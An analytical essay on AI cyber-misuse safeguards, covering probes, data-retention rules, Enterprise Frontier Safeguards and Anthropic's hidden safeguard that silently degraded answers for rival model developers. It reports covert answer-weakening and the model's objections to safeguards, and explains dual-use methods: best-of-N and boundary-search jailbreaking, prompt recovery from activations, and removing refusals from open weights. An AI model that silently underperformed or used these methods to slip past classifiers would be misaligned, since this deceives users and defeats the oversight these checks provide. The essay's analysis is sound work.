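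Anthropic is also trying to help defenders without giving them the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner that runs Mythos 5 on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't ask the scanner to write an exploit. But a list of flaws is still useful to an attacker, especially if the code is an open-source program that many other organizations run.

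### What a verified identity leaves open

Verification establishes who an applicant is and what work they do, but not whether a contract covers a particular scan. OpenAI allows members to test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and forbids them to exceed that permission, but it relies on them to comply. If a verified tester attacks a server outside the agreed scope, the prompt may look the same as one for an authorized test.

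Attackers also have reason to steal approved accounts, so OpenAI requires individual members to use hardware security keys, and Anthropic limits how long access keys remain valid. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

A verified user's model can also attack systems the user never meant to target, as happened in the exercises at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI now strongly encourages Daybreak members who use its coding agent to let a second system review risky actions before they run.

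### Allowing requests and investigating later

A developer could instead answer most dual-use requests and look for attackers by reviewing account activity. Honest users then get help immediately, without having to apply, and investigators can judge a whole campaign instead of one ambiguous script. The 832 banned accounts show that this can expose attackers whose individual requests might have looked like normal work.

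But the ban may come too late. The group behind the espionage campaign had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. A banned attacker keeps the malware and can try to open another account. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk or higher also rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain some of the increase. The study doesn't report how much damage the accounts did before Anthropic banned them or how many legitimate users it banned by mistake, and both figures are needed to judge this policy.

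Investigating afterwards works best when a single answer does limited harm and attackers need many answers. It suits requests for a proof of concept for a flaw that has a patch, but not requests for a working exploit for a flaw that nobody has patched, because one answer may be all the attacker needs.

### Models that nobody else monitors

All three policies assume that the developer runs the model. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the model's learned numbers, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Someone who runs their own copy can leave out the probe, and the developer then receives no scores. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal survived fine-tuning that removed a model's refusals, but the signal offers no protection if only the attacker can read it. A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can still use probes.

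*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that open-weight models answer more cyber misuse prompts than closed models do. The researchers work for Scale AI, which tests models for AI developers and other clients. In September 2026, the company gave six models 1,849 human-written prompts covering eight kinds of attack capability and 20 ways of getting a model to comply. A language model classified a response as a violation if it was oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model had a rate under 16%, and two had rates under 1%.

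These results measure how willing the models are to answer more than how dangerous their answers are. The judge didn't run the code, and a model that readily answers may write exploits that fail. The prompts also had no follow-ups, whereas a real attacker can try again after a refusal, so 44% may understate what the open-weight model would eventually provide. The differences among closed models also matter, because an attacker can choose the most permissive one.

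The comparison changes $H$ in the blocking rule. $H$ should include only the harm that an attacker couldn't have done with another tool. For a proof of concept of a known flaw, this may be close to zero, and Oathout and colleagues argue that refusing such help hurts the developer who asked, while the attacker gets it elsewhere. But a refused defender can also switch to an open-weight model, so each loses whatever advantage the blocked model has over the next best one.

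That difference is probably small for routine tasks and large for the hardest ones. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) reports that a company in Prague reproduced the few verifiable security capabilities Anthropic had shown, using a much smaller model and better surrounding software. But even Opus 4.8 fell far behind Mythos 5 at building working Firefox exploits, so some of a restricted model's abilities are not yet easy to replace.

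If a provider blocks everyone, neither defenders nor attackers can use its models' lead over open-weight models. Verified access lets approved defenders use that lead while open-weight models remain behind. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their programs as a way to use that period to find and fix flaws before attackers find them.

The advantage depends on how fast organizations install the fixes. A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, and a model can work from it, as Mythos 5 did in ExploitBench. A joint report by three security organizations, cited by CyberScoop, concluded that defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to exploit flaws faster than anyone can patch them. A company that receives 500 accurate findings but can fix only 20 a week needs almost six months to fix them all, and better access to models won't make it much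 safer during that time.

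## Privacy: what must be stored to judge a user

Investigators can compare an account's requests over several weeks only if someone has stored them. Many businesses pay for *zero data retention* (ZDR), under which the provider doesn't store a customer's prompts and answers after responding. Probes look well suited to these customers, because a probe produces its result while the model is still responding.

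### Scoring a request and deleting it

A probe needs each token's activations only for a moment, so the provider can act on the score and delete everything else. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the company's real-time safety classifiers, which are immediate checks of this kind, still apply to customers with zero data retention (ZDR).

Both a probe and a second language model that screens prompts can judge a request without storing it. The probe's main privacy benefit is that no additional system has to receive the text, which matters most if an outside company would otherwise do the screening.

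The privacy argument also fails if the provider deletes the text but saves the activations, for instance to train better probes later. Activations can contain everything the user wrote, even though they look like anonymous lists of numbers.

### Recovering a prompt from activations

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different prompts almost never produce the same activations. If $r(s;\theta)$ is the final list of activations at the last token of prompt $s$, in a model with learned numbers $\theta$, then with probability one

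$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta) \neq r(s';\theta)$$

The proof takes two prompts and considers the squared distance between their activations as a function of the model's parameters $\theta$. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that a random choice of $\theta$ has probability zero of landing in. The researchers construct one model that gives the two prompts different activations, so the function is not zero everywhere. Training starts from random parameters, and they show that the usual training steps can't move a model into the set where the distance is zero.

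The proof doesn't cover every model that companies run, because rounding the learned numbers to save memory breaks its assumptions. The researchers therefore also compared 100,000 prompts in pairs, about 5 billion comparisons, and found no two with the same activations. Tests on models with heavily rounded numbers found no matches either.

The SIPIT algorithm recovers a prompt from its activations one token at a time. This works because the activations at each position depend only on the token there and the tokens before it. Suppose a model's vocabulary is three words, "scan", "patch" and "delete", and someone has obtained the activations for a two-word prompt.

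- The activations at the first position are (0.3, 1.1). The attacker runs the model on each word and gets (0.3, 1.1) for "scan", (0.9, 0.2) for "patch" and (−0.4, 0.7) for "delete". The first word is "scan".
- The activations at the second position are (1.2, 0.5). The attacker runs the model on "scan scan", "scan patch" and "scan delete", and only "scan delete" gives a match. The prompt is "scan delete".

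Guessing a prompt of $T$ tokens one token at a time takes at most $T \times V$ attempts with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, whereas guessing the whole prompt at once could take $V^T$. SIPIT also uses the size and direction of each mismatch to choose the next candidate. On a version of Llama 3.1 with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, it tried an average of 0.21% of the vocabulary, or about 270 tokens, per position. It recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts, in about nine minutes per prompt. On GPT-2, a much smaller model, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error, in 28 seconds on average.

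*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used a different search method and, in its most thorough setting, recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly from GPT-2's last layer. Most errors involved common function words, while content words were recovered almost perfectly. Such errors do little to protect privacy, because a prompt missing "the" can still reveal a company's name and its unpatched software. The method can also detect its own failures without the original text, so an attacker would know which recovered prompts to trust.

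Both methods need the model's weights and the activations at every position. A thief who stole only the activations from a closed model could not run either method. The provider has the weights too, so it hasn't really deleted a prompt if it keeps these activations. Keeping only the last token's activations would be safer, because nobody has published an efficient way to recover a whole prompt from them. But anyone with the model and those activations could still test a guess by running a suspected prompt and checking whether the activations match.

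Providers can also keep the KV cache, the numbers that each layer's attention will need again, to avoid processing a long prompt repeatedly. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists this as compatible with ZDR because the company keeps the cache in memory and promptly deletes it after it expires. Nikolaou and colleagues name a leaked KV cache as one way an attacker could get what SIPIT needs, so deleting the cache quickly is as important as not storing the text.

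Hidden prompts can be recovered without activations, from the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) raised the share of prompts recovered exactly from 17% to 60% in one case. A provider that reveals these probabilities to users may expose more than a provider that runs a probe and keeps the activations to itself.

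### A stored score is a record about a person

Nobody can reconstruct a prompt from one probe score, because many prompts produce the same score. Saving scores from more probes weakens this protection. Each raw token score from a linear probe gives one equation about the token's activations. If a layer has 4,096 activations per token, the scores from 4,096 sufficiently different probes are enough to solve for all of them. A handful of probes reveals far less, but a provider that saves hundreds of scores for every token is keeping a partial copy of the activations.

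Even a single score can harm a user if the provider attaches it to their account. A flag for seeking help with a cyberattack is a serious accusation, and when attacks are rare, most such flags are wrong. If the provider keeps the flags but deletes the text, wrongly flagged users have no evidence to clear themselves.

Anthropic may keep the prompts and answers in a flagged session for up to two years, even for a customer with ZDR. Its general terms allow it to keep safety classification scores linked to violations for up to seven years, and ZDR doesn't cover the results of its safety classifiers. A score could therefore outlast the text it was based on by five years. Anthropic's data retention documentation doesn't mention probes, so it is unclear whether the stored results include a probe's own score or only the combined verdict of the probe and classifier.

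### Why Anthropic began storing conversations

Anthropic introduced a stricter rule with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. It required every prompt and answer to be stored for 30 days for Mythos-class models, which include both. Customers with ZDR had to give it up to use these models, but they could do so in one workspace and keep it in the rest. If they didn't give it up, the software rejected their requests to Fable 5.

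Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the reason that some attacks become visible only across many requests. One example is *best-of-N jailbreaking*, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one gets through. Suppose each variation has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

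A classifier that stops 99% of attempts would thus almost certainly fail against this attacker if it forgot each attempt.

Storing only the scores would help here, since 299 flagged attempts from one account are suspicious whatever they contained. It would not help when an attacker divides the work into harmless-looking pieces, because each piece can get a low score. Requests to list the software on a server, explain an error message and format a table of addresses look suspicious only if a monitor can link them all to the same stranger's network. Scores alone could also miss a stolen account, because the thief's requests may look ordinary one at a time and stand out only when compared with what the account's owner usually does.

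Stored text also lets the provider apply new methods to old conversations. If researchers discover a jailbreak in week three, they can search the previous weeks for it. They could also run a new probe on old conversations, because the model can recompute the activations from the same text. Scores saved in week one can't be used to check for something researchers only thought of later.

These arguments justify storing data for some period, but not for 30 days in particular. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic never argued for that number. An attacker who takes one step every two weeks would leave at most three steps in a 30-day record.

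Under the rule, no Anthropic employee could read the data by default. A small group of approved reviewers could read conversations the automated systems had flagged, and a log they could not alter recorded every access. Anthropic deleted the rest after 30 days, unless the law required otherwise, and promised not to train models on it.

### The objection from regulated customers

Banks, hospitals and law firms often accepted the security argument but could not use the models. They would have had to tell their clients that Anthropic held their data, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal storage rules. Some hold privileged legal documents or drug safety reports that only people with the right clearance may read, so their main objection was to Anthropic's staff acting as reviewers.

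CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that storage would have violated privacy rules, including the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, and that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its secret questions.

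Anthropic had warned in a risk report, quoted in Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, that the policy would pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. OpenAI didn't follow, and on August 19 it published *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which reaffirmed zero data retention for eligible customers of its most advanced models.

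Anthropic announced a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in their own internal applications with no data retention. This concession is hard to reconcile with the claim that the models needed stored data to be safe. Anthropic may have judged that established companies posed less risk than the average customer, or it may have accepted more risk to keep their business. For almost three months, the real-time probes and classifiers had to work without stored records for these accounts.

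### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

EFS entered public beta on November 23, 2026. It moves the stored conversations to the customer and leaves the monitoring to software that Anthropic wrote. A request goes through these steps:

1. **The usual checks.** The real-time safeguards examine the request and the answer, as they do for everyone.
2. **Storage.** The service transfers the prompt and answer to the customer's own cloud storage and promptly deletes its temporary copies. According to Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, the records can also include the model's reasoning. Metz reports that the customer must keep prompts and responses for 30 days.
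3. **Encryption.** The customer holds the keys and decides who may use them. In the arrangement that Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* describes for customers' chats and files, the cloud provider's audit log records every operation that Anthropic performs with the key.
4. **Scanning.** Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, carries out what Metz calls occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. It looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, for stolen credentials, and for agents that go beyond what their users intended.
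5. **A Safety Case.** If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a report. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, lists its contents as the category of harm, the status of the case and the identification numbers of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or answers.
6. **Review.** The customer and Anthropic both receive an alert. Anthropic can't open the conversations. The customer's security team reviews them and has seven days to respond.

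The scans in step 4 read conversations, and the customer's storage holds text. Nothing Anthropic has published about EFS mentions activations. Anthropic had probes on all Fable 5 traffic from launch, which reduced the computation needed to check each request, but it still concluded that it needed to store a record of requests.

The design leaves the review to the customer, who has evidence that Anthropic lacks. Anthropic can't tell from a prompt whether a bank has approved a penetration test, but the bank's security team can check its records and ask the employee whose account sent the request. If the employee never sent it, the bank learns that the password was stolen. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* describes the kind of attack the scans are meant to detect. In that operation, which targeted about 50 organizations, one AI agent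 assigned tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

The review works badly if the customer is the attacker. A criminal group that qualified through a front company would receive the alert about its own campaign, and could close the case or learn what had triggered the alert. Anthropic would still see the category of harm and could watch for repeated cases, but it could not read the text to check the customer's explanation. Selecting customers carefully reduces this risk, and Anthropic can also withdraw access.

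Customers may also have trouble checking the alerts. Exame reports that the stored records are in a protected format that the customer's own staff can't read directly. To see what a flagged transcript contains, a security team would presumably have to find the same conversation in the company's own logs. A company without such logs would know that a conversation looked dangerous but not what it contained.

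EFS also doesn't cover several ways of using Claude, including uploaded files, batches of requests and Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic stores transcripts of the agent's sessions until the customer deletes them. Anthropic expects the most serious abuse in long agent tasks, and customers who run such tasks through this service don't get the new privacy protection.

### Could a probe run where the provider can't look?

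In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which addresses the same problem. Like EFS, it uses software to look for patterns across related requests. It can scan data on the customer's servers, or encrypted data on OpenAI's servers that OpenAI says its staff have no keys to decrypt. OpenAI receives "a narrowly defined safety signal", according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

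The table compares the arrangements for business customers.

| | Anthropic's June rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | With Anthropic, or with the cloud provider on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud | In the customer's cloud storage | With the customer, or encrypted at OpenAI |
| Who controls the keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer supplies its own | The customer | Not OpenAI's staff, according to the company |
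| Who may read a flagged conversation | Approved reviewers at Anthropic | The customer's staff | Not OpenAI's staff, apart from legal exceptions |
| What the AI company learns | The full text | An alert and some metadata | A label for the type of activity |

In all three arrangements, software still reads the text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, stresses that hiding data from a company's employees is different from hiding it from the company's systems. The software has to decrypt a conversation to scan it. When the article appeared, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit or explained in detail how its software would read data that its staff could not.

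OpenAI is also testing *private inference*, which would hide prompts and answers from the company even while the model processes them. Metz reports that it is in alpha, an early trial stage. OpenAI has not explained the method in that report, but in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI employee Tetali discusses two technologies that could support it. *Confidential computing* uses a processor that isolates a program's memory, so even the machine's operator can't read it. *Remote attestation* lets the processor prove to a customer which program is running before the customer sends any data.

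A probe could run in such a system. The customer's software would encrypt the prompt, and the isolated program would decrypt it and run the model. The model has to compute activations to answer, so the program could apply the probe's weights to them and send out only the result. OpenAI's staff would not be able to read the text.

The people who maintain the probe would then be unable to look at flagged requests to find out why it raised false alarms, or to collect new attacks from real traffic as training examples. Each update would also change the program, so customers would have to check and accept the new version. They could use attestation to confirm which weights it contained, but the weights wouldn't show them what the probe responds to.

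Privacy also depends on how much information leaves the system. A yes-or-no flag can reveal at most one bit about each request. A label chosen from 1,000 categories can reveal about ten bits, enough to distinguish a question about network attacks from one about a medical condition or a lawsuit. Releasing only a label protects users well if the list of labels is short and public, but less well if the provider can extend the list without telling anyone.

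Private inference doesn't solve the problem that led to the 30-day rule either. An isolated probe that keeps nothing between requests will miss the same attacks split across requests that an ordinary probe misses. To catch them, the system must keep some information from one request to the next, and the provider must decide where to store it and who holds the key.

### Who still has the June terms

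EFS is optional and open only to eligible organizations. Other commercial customers who use Fable still have their conversations stored for at least 30 days under the standard policy. Mint's *Anthropic data retention policy changed* reported in September that the June policy remained in force for non-enterprise customers. The June policy changed nothing for people on Anthropic's Free, Pro and Max plans, because the company already kept their conversations.

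Large companies had the most influence on the new system. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, more than 100 customers helped design it, and the company talked with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider globally important. Besides large budgets, these customers had legal duties that Anthropic could not ignore.

A freelance security tester's questions are more likely than most to set off the cyber classifiers. A flag can extend storage of the conversation from 30 days to two years and allow an Anthropic reviewer to read it. The conversation may describe a client's unpatched flaws, so the tester has more to lose from a false flag than most users.

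### Courts, police and the employee behind the account

A company that stores conversations to prevent cyberattacks can't guarantee that others will use them only for that purpose. In the *New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones users had erased. OpenAI said that customers with zero data retention (ZDR) were unaffected, because it never had their data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company has addressed whether a court could obtain logs on a customer's servers in a suit against the AI company.

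Where the conversation is stored also determines whom the police would have to ask for it. Under the June terms, Anthropic has the conversation and may have to hand it over. Under EFS, the customer has the conversation, and Anthropic has only an alert with a category such as cyber misuse. An investigator who obtained only the alert would not have the evidence behind it.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* reports that OpenAI already makes an exception to ZDR under which it may keep images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review and reporting. A similar exception for cyber misuse would be much harder to justify, because a reviewer can decide whether an image is illegal by looking at it, but can't tell from an exploit whether its user has permission to attack the target.

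Notice and appeal are also incomplete. An EFS alert goes to the customer's security team, and the customer has seven days to reply to Anthropic. The employee whose account triggered the alert may learn of it only if the employer chooses to tell them. Suppose a thief uses an employee's stolen key to plan an attack. The Safety Case would cite transcripts from that employee's account, and the employee would be the best person to explain that they weren't using it at the time. Under a fair procedure, the employee would be asked about the flagged conversation before anyone treats the alert as a finding, and the conversation would be kept long enough for them to answer.

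## The same tool pointed at other targets

An employee flagged for cyber misuse can contest the alert only if they know what the software was set to detect. The developer decides what a probe detects, and changing that takes little more than a new set of labelled examples.

### New labels, new detector

The three-number probe from the earlier examples, with $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and $b = -1$, was trained on labels that marked cyberattack requests as positive. Suppose the developer instead marks requests about training large language models as positive, and training produces the weights $(-1, 0.5, 2)$ with the same constant. Each request below has one token to keep the arithmetic short.

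| Request | Activations | Output of the cyber probe | Output of the AI-development probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an exploit for this server | (1.5, 0.2, 0.8) | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| Spread this training run over 10,000 chips | (0.1, 0.6, 1.8) | 0.38 | 0.94 |

The language model, the activations and the formula are the same in both columns, and only the weights differ.

Detecting who is discussing a subject is also easier than detecting criminal intent, because the owner doesn't need to know whether the user has permission for anything.

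A developer can also change which requests are blocked within a subject. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code but still blocks them from doing so in compiled programs. Fable 5 treated both as suspicious. Opus 5 still uses a probe followed by a language-model classifier, so knowing the design isn't enough to tell which rule applies.

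### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026, with a safeguard against people who use it to build competing frontier models. In its launch post, Anthropic listed cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation* (training another model on Claude's answers) as the areas its classifiers covered, and promised to tell users about every fallback. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) points out that the post left out the safeguard against building competing models. Anthropic disclosed that safeguard only in the 319-page system card.

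The original passage covered requests about "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that prepare training data, connecting many chips for a training run, or designing AI chips. Fable would still answer, but less effectively, and the user would get no notice. Anthropic named three possible methods:

- *Prompt modification* changes the text that the model receives.
- *Steering vectors* change its activations while it works.
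- *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* trains a small set of extra weights, which the software can switch on for selected requests.

Steering is closely related to probing, but it adds a list of numbers $v$ to the activations instead of multiplying them by one:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Zhao and colleagues did this when they added a refusal direction and made Llama 3 decline harmless requests. Anthropic didn't say what its vectors represented, or which of the three methods it was actually using.

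It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 300 requests in a million, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The estimate doesn't show how many of those requests would come from people building frontier models.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports immediate criticism from open-source developers and from safety researchers who usually side with Anthropic. On June 10 the company apologized and said it would make the safeguard visible. It revised the card the next day.

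| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| What the user gets | A weaker answer from Fable 5 | An answer from Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's apps; by default, a refusal on the API |
| Notice | None | The app names the model that answered; the API gives a reason |
| Detection | "Detection methods", not described | "Classifiers", type not stated |
| Expected effect | About 0.03% of traffic | No estimate, but a warning of more false positives |

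The June 25 edition of the card lists no further change to this safeguard.

### Did a probe do the detecting?

Anthropic hasn't said how the system recognized the requests. The original passage doesn't describe the method, and "classifiers" in the revised card could refer to a probe, a text classifier or the two together. Anthropic's cyber safeguard for the same model combines a probe with a language-model classifier, so it could have used both here.

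Commentators disagree about whether the first version used a classifier. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* assumes that one triggered the hidden changes. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, says in a later note that Anthropic changed the safeguard "to also use a classifier", which implies that the first version had none. If only 0.03% of traffic was affected, something must have selected those requests, but Lambert may have meant the kind of classifier that triggers a visible fallback. The steering vectors don't settle the question, because a developer can use a text classifier to decide when to steer.

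The case is therefore evidence of what a developer may do after detecting a subject, and only indirect evidence about probes.

### Why Anthropic hid it

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's explanation that users can test a visible safeguard by trial and error, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company said an invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, which let it ship quickly with few false positives.

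The argument has some force. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 versions of a request, ordered from bland to blatant, and a classifier flags everything past some point in the list. If each attempt returns a clear yes or no, the attacker can find that point in about ten tries by halving the list each time. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* cites boundary-point jailbreaking, a method from the UK AI Security Institute that improves prompts according to whether a classifier flags them. To compensate, a developer has to flag many requests that are close to the forbidden ones. A slightly worse answer reveals much less about whether the classifier flagged the request.

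In the discussion under that essay, one reader argued that a well-funded adversary would soon learn to recognize the weakened answers. Another doubted this, because someone who has never seen the model's full ability on such work has nothing to compare the answers with. But a rival could compare Fable's answers with those of Opus 4.8, and would become suspicious if the cheaper model did better.

But hiding fallbacks to keep attackers from learning about the boundary also prevents honest users from reporting mistakes. After the change, a reader of the essay got a fallback while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. Opus 4.8's answer was good enough that the reader would not have known about the fallback without the notice. Under the first version, the reader would have had no reason to complain, and Anthropic would have had one fewer example for improving the detector.

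Another question in the essay is why Anthropic didn't use silent weakening against cyberattacks, which seem more urgent. One good reason not to is that it can harm defenders. A company that asks for a security review and gets a deliberately poor one may conclude that its software is safe and release it. A refusal delays the company, but the company knows that nobody has done the review.

Hidden weakening also conflicted with Anthropic's own standard for Claude. Forethought notes that under Claude's constitution, the document that sets out its intended values, the model should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short. Training a model to follow this rule doesn't help users if the surrounding software can override it.

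### Slowing rivals for safety or for profit

Anthropic says it is concerned that Fable could help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally strong safeguards. The argument comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which is much less certain than the safeguard might suggest. The report concluded that it wasn't obvious whether faster AI progress raises or lowers the overall risk. Faster progress leaves less time to study each generation of models, improve safeguards and pass regulation. But it may also preserve the lead of democracies over authoritarian states, and it may bring advanced AI while hardware is still scarce, which would limit how fast it could spread.

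The February report said Anthropic might speed up others through distillation, leaked or inferred technical secrets, and the effect of its success on investment and computing power. It didn't mention a rival using Claude as an engineer. The June card added that concern because recent models could speed up their own development. In that card, Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and had not doubled the pace of the company's progress. The safeguard therefore depends on the view that a smaller speedup is already dangerous in the wrong hands.

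Critics thought Anthropic was protecting its lead. Lambert wrote that the measure seemed more about Anthropic's competitive position than about safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic kept its best model for its own frontier research while limiting everyone else's research, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated. Anthropic had also filed confidentially that month to go public, which gave it another reason to protect its market.

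The two motives are hard to separate because both lead to the same action. One test would be whether Anthropic exempts developers whose safeguards match its own, since it would have little reason to hold them back if danger were its only concern. The terms of service contain no such exemption. The clause quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* forbids using Claude to develop any competing product, and can be read to cover training almost any AI model. But an exemption would be awkward to run, since Anthropic would have to judge its competitors' safety.

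Anthropic later gave a third reason. A spokesperson said that the safeguards keep Claude from eroding the American lead in chips and the software that runs on them, for instance by optimizing chips that foreign adversaries have developed (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). This reason fits the chosen subjects well but not the people affected, because a classifier for chip design questions will flag an American graduate student as readily as a foreign laboratory, and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time.

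### Apparent distress in the model

Anthropic also recorded a concern about *model welfare*, the possibility that a model has experiences or preferences that matter morally. Early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in deployed copies of Mythos 5, accompanied by apparent distress. Anthropic then tracked distress using the model's behavior and internal probes, and found no increase in the version it launched.

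In interviews during development, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 internal documents about the safeguards, and the model's answers included objections. Anthropic says it had resolved the main objections by launch. The model's answers favored the later, visible version of the safeguards, although some objections remained.

None of this shows that the model suffered. A distress probe detects a pattern that resembles distress in its training examples, and a model's stated preferences partly reflect how its developer trained it. The reasoning failures matter regardless of one's view on welfare, because they show that weakening one ability in a running model can disrupt its other work. Anthropic expected minimal side effects from the version it released, but users could not check this.

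### From competitors to critics

Forethought, a research organization, worries that a company could use the same tool to make other hidden changes. A classifier could detect a sensitive question and trigger a less honest answer, or one that favors a particular company or government. The change could apply only to members of one political party, or to a single person. It would be easier to hide than a change to training, because the company could switch it on and off quickly and most users would never encounter it. Governments that have pressed social media companies to hide or promote certain speech could press AI companies in the same way.

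These cases are hypothetical. Neither Forethought nor the critics of Fable 5 give an example of anyone using probes against political dissent, journalism or union activity. Government pressure on an AI company over surveillance is better documented. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic objected to contract language that would have let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labeled the company a supply chain risk, which limited defense contractors' use of its products. The dispute was about how the government could use Claude and didn't involve probes on other people's conversations.

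Nothing technical would stop an employer that runs its own model from training a probe on messages about organizing a union. Suppose 50 of its 10,000 employees are organizing, each employee has one conversation with the model, and the probe has the error rates that McKenzie and colleagues measured. The probe would flag about 21 organizers and 100 other employees. If the employer punished everyone flagged, more than four-fifths of them would not be organizers.

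If an employer used a probe to find labor organizers, a more accurate probe would flag fewer bystanders but expose more organizers. Better accuracy makes a cyber probe fairer, but it can't fix a detector whose purpose is wrong. Banning probes wouldn't remove the danger, because an employer could also screen the text of conversations. Probes mainly reduce the computation needed to examine every conversation.

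### When knowledge about harm helps an attacker

Research on probes can also help someone weaken a model's safeguards. To build a good probe, researchers find out where a model represents harmfulness or refusal. Anyone who can change the model's activations or weights can use that knowledge to suppress those representations. The "abliterated" models in the laboratory tests, which had lost their tendency to refuse, are an example.

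This requires control of the model. The user of a closed model can't add a steering vector, so the risk is greatest for open-weight models and for closed models whose weights someone has stolen. Users of closed models benefit less directly. For example, they could use GAVEL's public rules to practice against a copy of the detector.

Keeping the research secret would also hurt defenders, who need results such as Zhao and colleagues' separation of harmfulness from refusal to put a probe in the right place. General findings of this kind seem worth publishing, since people who modify open models can already remove refusals without them. The weights of a probe in live use seem better kept private, because they would help someone attack that system and other researchers would learn little from them.

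### Which limits would work

**Notice** to users is the limit Anthropic adopted in June. Users who know about a fallback can check the answer elsewhere or report a mistake. Notice also gives attackers feedback, but Anthropic accepts that drawback for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a successful evasion could do more immediate harm. Secrecy is therefore hard to justify for AI research. However, a notice about one intervention doesn't rule out others that users aren't told about.

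A published list of targets would address that if it were complete and easy to find. Fable's launch post met neither condition. The list also has to be specific. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reports that safety researchers could not tell whether their own work counted as frontier development, since studying how training affects a model involves much of the same engineering. A few borderline examples on each side would help them more than a category name. Opus 5's distinction between source code and compiled programs is clear enough for a user to apply.

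Forethought proposes that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that change answers only for some requests, and that employees be free to report violations. It also wants companies to publish a "system spec" describing how the whole product behaves, including the software around the model. Such promises are easy to make, and Forethought calls the protection weak until outsiders can verify them.

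An **outside audit** could provide that verification, but only with access to the company's systems. Suppose an auditor sends ordinary requests to a model with a hidden safeguard that affects 0.03% of them. The chance that 1,000 requests include at least one affected answer is

$$1 - 0.9997^{1000} \approx 26\%$$

With 10,000 requests it rises to 95%, but the auditor would still have to recognize one slightly weak answer among thousands. If the intervention applied only to one other person, no number of requests from the auditor's account would reveal it. The auditor therefore needs the list of active interventions, the rules that trigger them, and the examples used to train each detector.

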